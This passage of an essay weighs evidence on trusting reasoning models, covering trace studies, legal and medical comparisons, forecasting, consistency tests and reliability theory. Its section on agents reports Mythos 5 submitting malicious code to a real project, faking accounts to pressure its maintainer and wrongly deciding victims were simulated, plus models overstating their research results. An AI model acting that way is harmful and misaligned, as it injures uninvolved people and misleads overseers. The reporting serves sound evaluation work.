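Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their figures, it fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with traces, although they claim in their introduction that traces significantly increased it.

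The groups are too small, though, to establish that traces are informative. Each acceptance rate comes from only 96 to 100 judgements and is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. A rough calculation from the published counts, treating every judgement as independent, suggests that showing the trace could lower or raise acceptance of wrong answers by up to 14 points. By the same calculation, the trace's advantage over the answer alone in helping people tell right from wrong could be anywhere from −4 to +34 points.

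The paper's statistical tests don't settle the matter either, because they compare each group only with the group that saw both sides, never the trace with the answer alone. Two relevant comparisons reached the usual threshold for significance. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with both sides (*p* = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided argument as with both sides (*p* = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for making four comparisons on each outcome. There was no reliable difference between the trace and both sides in accuracy (*p* = 0.933) or in accepting wrong answers (*p* = 0.139).

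The best format also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 74% of answers correctly with the trace and 67% with both sides. Most of their mistakes would be rejecting correct answers, and they would score 95% by accepting everything. People would probably accept more answers from a model they knew was this reliable, but arguments against an answer are most useful where errors are common.

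Better evidence for the researchers' worry comes from people's ratings of whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 36% and 67%. Feeling that they had understood the trace was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right. However, people gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed its conclusion.

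The one-sided arguments scored highest on the same question, with 83% of responses calling them helpful, compared with 56.5% for traces. People felt that they understood how the model had reached its answer after reading arguments for it by DeepSeek-V3, a different model that had no part in producing the answer.

### Errors that readers miss

Most participants couldn't be expected to find the faulty step in the engineering problems, which were too hard for them to check. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues planted errors that an attentive reader could notice. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description, a model's moral verdict on the situation and the model's step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning when told to explain itself, so these were not the traces of a reasoning model.

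The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and introduced one of three kinds of error into the rest: an omission, a contradiction or a hallucination. For example, if a picture showed a man riding away on a bicycle, with a note that his neighbour had lent it to him, reasoning with an omission would leave out the loan. Reasoning with a contradiction would mention the loan but then treat the bicycle as stolen. Reasoning with a hallucination might invent a detail, such as a broken lock.

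| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and inventions, but about 60% missed the omissions. These figures probably overstate how well people catch errors, because the study asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and people reading a model's reasoning at work get no such prompt.

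People who noticed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed one gave it 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. So people lowered their trust when they noticed errors, but a high rating can mean either that someone checked the reasoning and found it sound or that they overlooked a flaw.

Omissions are also common in practice. When GPT-5.2 examined the reasoning of six models on 200 of these scenarios, it found omissions in 56% to 68% of the explanations, depending on the model. Some of these may be harmless, since people also skip steps that seem too obvious to mention. But leaving out the hint behind an answer is also an omission, and readers are even less likely to notice it if they don't know there was a hint.

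Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using words such as "perhaps" in one version and "clearly" or "without doubt" in another, and checked that this did not change its length. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the effect of tone.

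The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize reasoning less. That may be right, but the three figures average 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning in the table (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%), so they seem to include reasoning with no planted error. If so, a confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors of any kind, even ones that weren't there, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

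### Formats and tools for reading traces

If people miss errors because traces are long and disorderly, better presentation might help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. In some, the model first set out a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, while in another it just worked through the problem step by step. They planted a single error in some of the reasoning and asked 50 people to find it.

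People preferred reasoning presented as plans or broken into smaller problems, but plain steps were more helpful for finding errors. The preferred formats also led people to report more errors in correct reasoning, and to have high trust but little willingness to check. A company that chose the format its users liked best could therefore make errors harder to find. For the factual problems, Lim and colleagues could plant errors cleanly in only two of the six formats, so the comparison of all six depends on the arithmetic and logic problems.

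*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for inspecting the raw reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each trace into four phases, from defining the problem to giving the final answer, and summarizes each phase. Readers see the result as either a set of blocks or a timeline, and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people tried both displays and the raw trace. They understood the model's approach more accurately and with less effort using either display than using the raw trace.

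Understanding what a model did is useful, but people can understand it and still miss a mistake. The tool also adds the second model's opinion. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 calculates that Betty needs $5 more for a $100 wallet, then rechecks the sum several times. In Gemini's summary of that phase, the model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". Someone who reads only the summary has to trust that the checks were rigorous. An experiment in which people used the tool to decide which answers to accept, when some were wrong, would show whether it improves their decisions as well as their understanding.

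Other remedies try to change how people think instead of how the reasoning looks. In Raees and Papangelis's review, measures that made people think harder had some success in reducing misplaced reliance, while explaining the advice through examples or important features had no effect. Chen and colleagues used one such measure, making people commit to an answer before they saw the model's, but seeing the reasoning still increased agreement. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used people without relevant expertise, and experts may respond differently.

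### What users do in real conversations

In experiments, researchers pay people to judge answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how often users question a model without being asked to. It analyses 489,283 pairs of messages, each an assistant's reply and the user's next message, from conversations that users had chosen to make public (ShareChat) or had agreed to let researchers use (WildChat).

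In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Another model sorted these responses, labeling questions like "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" as checking, and corrections or alternative answers as challenging. Users checked or challenged the reply 28.7% of the time and otherwise carried on without visibly questioning it.

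Users may have checked some of the other 71.3% of replies too, because someone who looked up the answer elsewhere, found it correct and moved on would count as accepting it. The 28.7% is also uncertain. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the messages the model had labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages the model missed. The records also don't show which replies were right, so it's unclear whether users questioned the ones that were wrong.

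How often users questioned replies also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of replies. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because people quickly notice a bad answer when a program fails to run.

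The evidence on visible reasoning is mixed. When a reply came with a saved reasoning trace, users leaned towards challenging the reply over checking it in ShareChat, but towards checking it in WildChat, after allowing for topic, model and length. The collections differ in their users, models and recording methods, any of which could explain the reversal. Some users may not have read the trace. These conversations therefore don't show whether visible reasoning makes people more or less careful.

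Checking a model's claims can be hard work. Nearly a third of the replies mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A user who wanted to see the evidence usually had to ask for it or find it.

### Whether a humanlike manner makes the difference

Palod and colleagues suspect that traces persuade people because they resemble how a human expert would work through a problem. DeepSeek's developers had a similar concern about R1's first-person style. None of the experiments described here separates this explanation from others.

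Chen and colleagues varied whether people saw reasoning and how much they saw, but all of it was in the first person. Their result suggests that length matters little, at least between one argument and three. In Palod and colleagues' study, the traces differed from the written arguments in style, but also in length, content and the model that produced them. Park and colleagues controlled for length and changed only how confident the wording sounded. People can sound hesitant or certain, so neither version was clearly more humanlike.

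*Watching AI Think* (2026) comes closest to testing how seeing a model's reasoning changes trust. People discussed a habit or feeling that troubled them, and the study compared three versions of a chatbot: one whose visible thinking was emotionally supportive, one whose visible thinking stressed expertise, and one that showed no thinking. People saw the supportive version as warmer and more empathic, and the expert version as more competent and trustworthy. The style of visible thinking can therefore change how people see a chatbot. But both kinds of thinking expressed humanlike attitudes, and the findings are about people's impressions, not whether they followed bad advice.

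*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth, competence and empathy in more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. People gave warmer chatbots higher ratings on every outcome, including how humanlike they seemed. However, the study looked at how the chatbot talked to people, not how its reasoning looked.

There is some evidence that seeing a model's reasoning makes people agree with it more often, but not that they do so because it sounds like a person thinking. A direct test would give two groups the same reasoning steps, with the same length and degree of confidence, and change only how humanlike they sound. One group might read "Wait, I should look at the debts too. They're over the limit, so I can't approve this." The other would read "Second condition: level of debt. The debts exceed the limit, so the application does not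 qualify." Half the answers would be wrong, and the researchers would count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. If the first group accepted more wrong answers but no more right ones, the humanlike style would be causing overreliance.

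## How reasoning models perform on professional decisions and in use

The most direct way to test a model's reliability is to give it decisions to make and count its mistakes. This works however the model reasons, and whether or not its trace sounds human. The count is more informative when it can be compared with professionals' mistakes on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone.

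### One lawsuit, 61 judges and GPT-5

Law offers an unusually good comparison because sitting judges took part in an experiment. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges a fictional lawsuit about a car accident, and *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-5 the same case materials.

In the lawsuit, Gary Rodgers had an accident that badly injured his friend and passenger, Beatrice Parker. A court had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other. The judge sat in a third state and only had to decide which of the two laws applied.

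- Wyoming courts follow a rule: they apply the law of the state where the accident happened.
- South Dakota courts follow a looser standard: they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived.

The researchers created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the state where the accident happened, and which of the two friends deserved more sympathy. Each judge decided one version and had 50 minutes to read the facts, both sides' arguments and the legal sources. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

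GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and the judges followed it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on either. The percentages that Posner and Saran report for each version imply the following numbers of judges:

| Court | Judges | Judges who followed the law | GPT-5 runs that followed the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 13 | 10 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (standard) | 48 | 22 (46%) | 100 of 100 |

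Of the judges' 29 departures, 26 came under the South Dakota standard, where it is least clear that they were mistakes. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the standard allows only one answer. It tells judges to weigh several things, including where the injury happened, and one judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place in Kansas. That is an ordinary legal argument, even if another lawyer might disagree with it. The Wyoming cases are a fairer test, and GPT-5 still did better than the judges there, though 13 judges is a very small sample.

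Many judges seem to have disliked the cap. When the South Dakota standard pointed to Nebraska law, which had no cap, 16 of 25 judges applied it. When the standard pointed to Kansas law, only 6 of 23 applied it. A judge who always chose Nebraska law would have "followed the law" in 54% of the cases the judges received, slightly more often than they did. Some departures from the law may have been simple errors, such as mistaking the state where Parker lived.

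GPT-5's perfect score comes from 200 runs on one dispute, which is more like asking one person the same question many times than testing 200 judges. The score shows only that GPT-5 was right about this lawsuit and very consistent. It probably didn't recall the answer from the published experiment, since it couldn't identify where the papers came from and sometimes credited them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

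Other models varied. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 92% of the time, and OpenAI's o4-mini 79%. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, reached 90%, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 scored 50% by choosing the friends' home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. Llama 4 Scout also scored 50%, but it tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did.

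### Whether strictness is a merit in a judge

An earlier experiment showed the same contrast more sharply. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had already decided. The defendant was either remorseful or defiant, and an earlier ruling supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The judges were harder on the defiant defendant and paid little attention to the earlier ruling. GPT-4o and the students followed the ruling and ignored the defendant's character. When the ruling supported upholding the remorseful defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, the students about 91% of the time, and the judges about 40%.

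Lawyers call the students' approach formalism. Legal realists argue that judges also weigh justice and consequences, and that they should. If experience makes judges less formalist, a model that decides like a student may lack something that judges learn on the job. But the experiment can't show whether the judges' departures from formalism reflect wisdom or bias. Its sample was also small, and the judges, oddly, upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction more often when the earlier ruling went against it.

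The case for strictness is strongest when the rule is clear, because people can then predict what the law will require and a legislature that sets a cap can expect courts to apply it. A judge who avoids the cap out of pity for Parker makes Rodgers pay more than the law allows.

But bad rules sometimes change because judges object to them. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps like this one, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment with the judges. A court of models that always applied the rule as written might never have done that.

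But those courts acted openly and gave constitutional reasons that other lawyers could examine, while the judges in the experiments mostly didn't. Few of their opinions on the car accident mentioned how the cap would affect Parker, and none of the opinions in the war crimes case mentioned sympathy, although it affected the rulings. Posner objects, in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that an AI's stated reasons may not be what determined its decision, but his own results suggest that the same is true of judges.

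Strictness therefore looks like a merit when the rule is clear. These experiments can't show whether it is also a merit when the law sets a standard, because a judge's use of discretion counts as an error in them. Anyone who wants a model to use discretion should also check that it can, since Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide as the federal judges had, and none worked.

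### Medical cases on paper

In both legal experiments, and in most medical comparisons, someone else had already established the facts. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Half the doctors could consult GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

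Unlike GPT-4, the models in OpenAI's o1 series are reasoning models. Peter Brodeur and colleagues later tested the series on the records of real emergency patients in Boston. Doctors who didn't know which diagnoses came from a model judged the model's to be more accurate than those of two experienced physicians, especially at the first stage, when the records contained the least information.

Those patients were real, but the model only read what the staff had written down. A doctor had already chosen what to ask and examine, and which complaints to record. The models were weak at choosing evidence in the four-button game, so a model that diagnoses well from notes could still miss a disease if it had to question the patient itself. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need trials that randomly assign patients to care with or without the model and then follow their health.

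### Forecasts and calibration

Forecasting avoids disputes about the right answer, because the event either happens or doesn't. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score. For one question it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25.

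*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects scores from ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real future events in which lower scores are better. In 2024, superforecasters, people with outstanding records at this kind of prediction, scored 0.096. The best language model scored 0.136 working alone and 0.122 when it also saw a human crowd's forecasts, about as good as the general public's score. A forecaster who gave every actual outcome a 69% chance would match the superforecasters, and one who gave it 63% would match the model working alone.

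Those scores come from the year the first reasoning models appeared, so they are a poor guide to current models. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), work with newer models in 2025 narrowed the gap to superforecasters but did not close it.

Testing newer models on old forecasting questions doesn't work well, because the outcomes may be in their training data. Telling the models to ignore those outcomes doesn't help much. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites an experiment in which models told to ignore what happened after a certain date still forecast differently from models trained without that information. A fair comparison is slow because it needs questions whose outcomes aren't known yet.

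For someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast, calibration matters as well. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) points out that better calibration doesn't guarantee a better Brier score, as an invented example shows. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Average calibration error | Brier score |
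|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 30% every day | Rain on 30 of 100 days | 0 | 0.21 |
| Dev | 80% on 30 days, 10% on 70 days | Rain on 27 of the 30 and 3 of the 70 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Cora's rain forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella because they don't separate wet days from dry ones. Dev's forecasts do, although the percentages are slightly off. If someone wants to use a model's stated confidence to choose which cases need a second look, it has to be well calibrated and also separate the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

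### Being right every time

GPT-5 ruled the same way each time it received the same version of the lawsuit. Earlier models were often less consistent. Posner and Saran cite a study in which some models from the GPT-4o period changed their answers to identical legal questions in up to half of queries.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that should be easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers gave 136 families to 18 models, and each model tried each question six times.

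They compared the usual score, accuracy on a single try, with a much stricter one. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. For a question that the model got right on *c* of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Six right answers give 1, but five give only 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of the four questions' scores. If a model gets three questions right every time and misses the fourth once, its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its family score is 33%.

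| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but more than 29 points behind on all 16 tries. Some of its failures were refusals, which are usually safer than wrong answers, but counting every refusal as correct would only raise its stricter score to about 67%.

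The single-try score is the right one for estimating how many mistakes to expect. At 97%, a model that handles 1,000 separate forms will get about 30 wrong. But people usually delegate a task after seeing the model get a few examples right, and the stricter score is a better guide to whether it will also get the next, slightly different case right when nobody is checking. The stricter score also matters when one mistake spoils the whole job, as when a program makes a long series of payments that each depend on the last.

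Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Running a model again can expose errors only on the questions it sometimes gets right. GPT-6.2 Astra had few such questions. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so asking it again would almost never have revealed a mistake.

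Switching to another company's model wouldn't always help either. In one group of four related questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they rarely failed the other three.

Most wrong answers included no warning that they might be wrong. Among the wrong answers that a judge model examined, 7% of those from OpenAI's models included doubts or alternatives, compared with 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. Nobody labelled the correct answers for doubts or alternatives, so it is unclear whether doubt indicates an error, even in Anthropic's models.

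### How people did on the same exam

The exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody asked people to repeat a question or try its variants. Four people each tried the original question in each family once, without a calculator. On the questions in the final exam, they were right 90.8% of the time. That is lower than the top five models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had dropped every question that more than one of the four people missed. If people's mistakes were random, only about 21% of people would get 16 answers right in a row. Real mistakes are probably less random, so the true figure could be much higher, but it is unknown.

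Models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies across 19 kinds. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person missed.

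This looks like the reverse of the match in effort that de Varda's group found, but how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may partly explain it. Each question had to make at least one older model fail. Simple pictures could do that, but a logic question probably had to be quite tricky, which would make it harder for people too. The result is still a useful warning, because a manager who gives a model only the cases that look easy may be giving it the ones it gets wrong.

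The models also had more trouble with images than with text. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On the stricter measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on families with only text, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting, its stricter score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points on vision. Because extra thinking barely helped with vision, a long trace about a photograph is little reason to believe that the model has seen it correctly.

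Some errors on text would be hard to spot from the trace. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the usual answer to a well-known riddle when one condition had been changed. In another 42 cases, mostly from small models, the steps reached the correct result but the final answer was different, so a reader who checked only the steps would have approved the response.

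The researchers looked for questions that models fail, so these percentages aren't error rates for everyday use. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most of the failures can't come from questions picked to defeat those particular models.

### What models say and what they do

Exams score a model's answers, but a model working as an agent also takes actions, which may not match what it says. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had access to the open internet and that the testers had switched off some safety filters. According to the report, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it.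 Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but that Anthropic described the behaviour as severe.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why this happened. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm real people, but it often attacked anyway in the same situations. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make attacks less common.

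One possible explanation is that the model didn't believe anyone would be hurt. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This was true in the recreated tests, so the attacks there are weaker evidence of indifference to harm than they seem. But the model reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that its arguments for this conclusion were invalid. If a model accepts bad arguments that nobody will be hurt, it will sometimes hurt someone. Such arguments could also mislead a person monitoring the trace, because the model would seem to be considering the consequences before it acts.

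Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use. The attack rates in these tests don't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had asked the agents to hack and removed some of the usual protections.

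The gap between a model's stated principles and its behaviour still matters for ordinary decisions. If a bank asked a model whether a loan officer should favour a manager's friend, the model would very likely answer no. That would show that the model can state the rule. To find out whether it follows the rule, the bank would have to compare the model's decisions on loan files with and without a note from the manager about the friendship.

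Models' reports of their own work need the same kind of check. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models' write-ups overstated these results.

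Epoch AI could measure the exaggeration because it had a human result to compare with. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a similar test in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens. In most workplaces, though, nobody has already done the work the model is reporting on, so a manager would need to rerun the key experiment or check the figures independently to notice an overstatement.

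## When a decision can be left to a model

A model's resemblance to people doesn't show that it is reliable. To infer reliability from resemblance, we have to assume that the model reasons as people do and that people who reason this way are usually dependable. Both assumptions are partly true, but the true parts aren't enough to support the conclusion.

The first premise has more support for some kinds of resemblance than for others. Models often spend more effort where people do and write the same kinds of steps. But their biases can be the opposite of people's, and there is little evidence that their internal process matches the human one.

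The second premise comes from our experience with people, in whom certain abilities tend to occur together. An accountant who can explain a tax rule clearly can almost certainly also read a receipt, remember what the client said yesterday and notice that a page is missing, so nobody needs to test these abilities separately. A model can have some abilities without the others that would usually accompany them in a person. Leading models that almost never miss a logic puzzle have trouble counting objects in a picture, and the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote much the same mix of steps as R1 but was far less accurate. A clear explanation is a good sign in a person largely because of the other abilities that usually accompany it, and a model may lack them.

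### What familiar reasons and errors are good for

Resemblance can still be useful because people can dispute reasons of a familiar kind. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant has too much debt, the applicant can show proof of having repaid it, whereas a score alone gives them nothing to dispute. This works even if the stated reason didn't cause the model's decision, as long as the bank treats the reason as binding and reconsiders when it turns out to be false. But a model asked to reconsider may keep the refusal and produce another plausible reason, so the bank should correct the file, run the model afresh and see whether the decision changes. A system that works nothing like a person could offer the same benefit, though, if it gave reasons that people can read and check.

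People can also plan for familiar errors. Companies require a second signature on large payments, and pilots read checklists aloud, because the mistakes people make in these tasks are well known. If a model anchors on an asking price as people do, hiding the price is a known remedy. Safeguards designed for human errors may not catch those of a model with unfamiliar weaknesses.

The best argument for models that reason like people is probably that their mistakes are familiar and so easier to plan for. But catching such a mistake in a particular case takes someone who doesn't make it too.

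### Reliability without explanation

The alternative is to judge a model by its results, as doctors often judge treatments. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

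Philosophers call the general position reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One of his examples is an espresso machine. After a good cup, the next one is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if the first cup was a lucky one from a bad machine.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this to computer simulations. A simulation can take so many steps that no person could follow and check them all, which makes it "epistemically opaque". Durán and Formanek hold that researchers can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to have reasons for thinking it reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons. The last column of this table applies them to reasoning models.

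| Source | For a simulation | For a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements | Compare its answers with known ones |
| Robustness | See whether differently built simulations give the same result | See whether other models, or other wordings, give the same answer |
| History | Look at past successes and failures | Look at this version's record on similar decisions |
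| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists | Ask specialists |

Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger sources than expert opinion, which they consider rather weak by itself. These sources apply imperfectly to reasoning models. A programmer can check whether a simulation solves the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody wrote down the procedure that a reasoning model is supposed to follow. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Durán has since extended the approach from simulations to algorithms in *Beyond Transparency*, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) defends it for medical AI.

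A model's track record covers only the kind of decision it was tested on. For example, a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. A reliabilist can fairly answer that nobody had tested the model on that decision. But someone had to understand why the prediction was accurate to see that this decision was different, so explanations can help people work out which decisions a track record covers.

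Accuracy is enough for deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, but some decisions, such as which treatment to choose, also depend on what the person affected wants. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch accept that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to follow their verdicts. But a patient choosing between surgery and medication may care more about keeping the use of a hand than about living slightly longer. If the doctor can't tell what a recommendation is based on, the two of them can't work out whether it suits the patient.

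### Whether machines face a double standard

Human decision-making is opaque too, and Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent it is. A loan officer can always give reasons, but the decision may have rested on a first impression of a well-dressed applicant. Judges must give reasons, yet appeal courts seldom overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

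On this view, the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. Parole decisions call for regular checks of the results whether a person or a program makes them, while film recommendations need much less checking. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give the kind of explanation people give. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that fewer night trips would have earned the cheapest rate. But they allow a stricter standard for machines that could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would otherwise be little point in using them.

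Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people and AI systems may be equally transparent but denies that this settles whether they should meet the same standard. The hidden processes in human thinking are similar from person to person and change slowly, whereas those in AI systems vary with their data and goals, change quickly, and could produce decisions that no person would make. The attack by Mythos 5 fits this concern, since few safeguards designed for employees anticipate one who decides that the people outside the office are simulated.

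Hill grants that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time. An organisation can partly meet these conditions by staying with one tested version of a model and repeating the tests before any update.

Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that nobody can punish an algorithm. They reply that punishment exists to counteract bad incentives, which machines don't have. That reply was more convincing in 2018 than it is for reasoning models, which are trained largely through rewards that can encourage the wrong behavior. Apart from punishment, someone should answer for a decision because the person it harmed may need compensation and somebody must have the authority to correct it.

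Finally, it is sometimes both possible and useful to learn more about a machine than about a person. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after software had repeatedly pushed its nose down. The kind of explanation a pilot might give, that the system registered the nose as too high, is correct but wouldn't help anyone prevent the next crash. Engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. A borrower who is refused a loan may need only a reason, but the people who maintain the system should be able to ask for more detail.

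### A reviewer who shares the model's mistakes

When people doubt a model, the usual safeguard is to have a person review its decisions. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer tends to be wrong on the same cases. Let *e*₁ be the model's error rate, *e*₂ the reviewer's, and *r* the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong about a case is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r* · √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) · *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

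The first term is the rate at which both would be wrong if their errors were unrelated. The second is how much that rate rises when both find the same cases difficult.

Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If *r* = 0, both are wrong on 1% of cases, so the reviewer catches 90% of the model's errors. If *r* = 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of cases, and the reviewer catches only 45%. Now suppose that an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 50. The average costs per decision are:

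| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Review, *r* = 0 | 1% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Review, *r* = 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 50 | 105 |

With these figures, review stops paying for itself when *r* goes above about 0.44, although the reviewer is as accurate as before.

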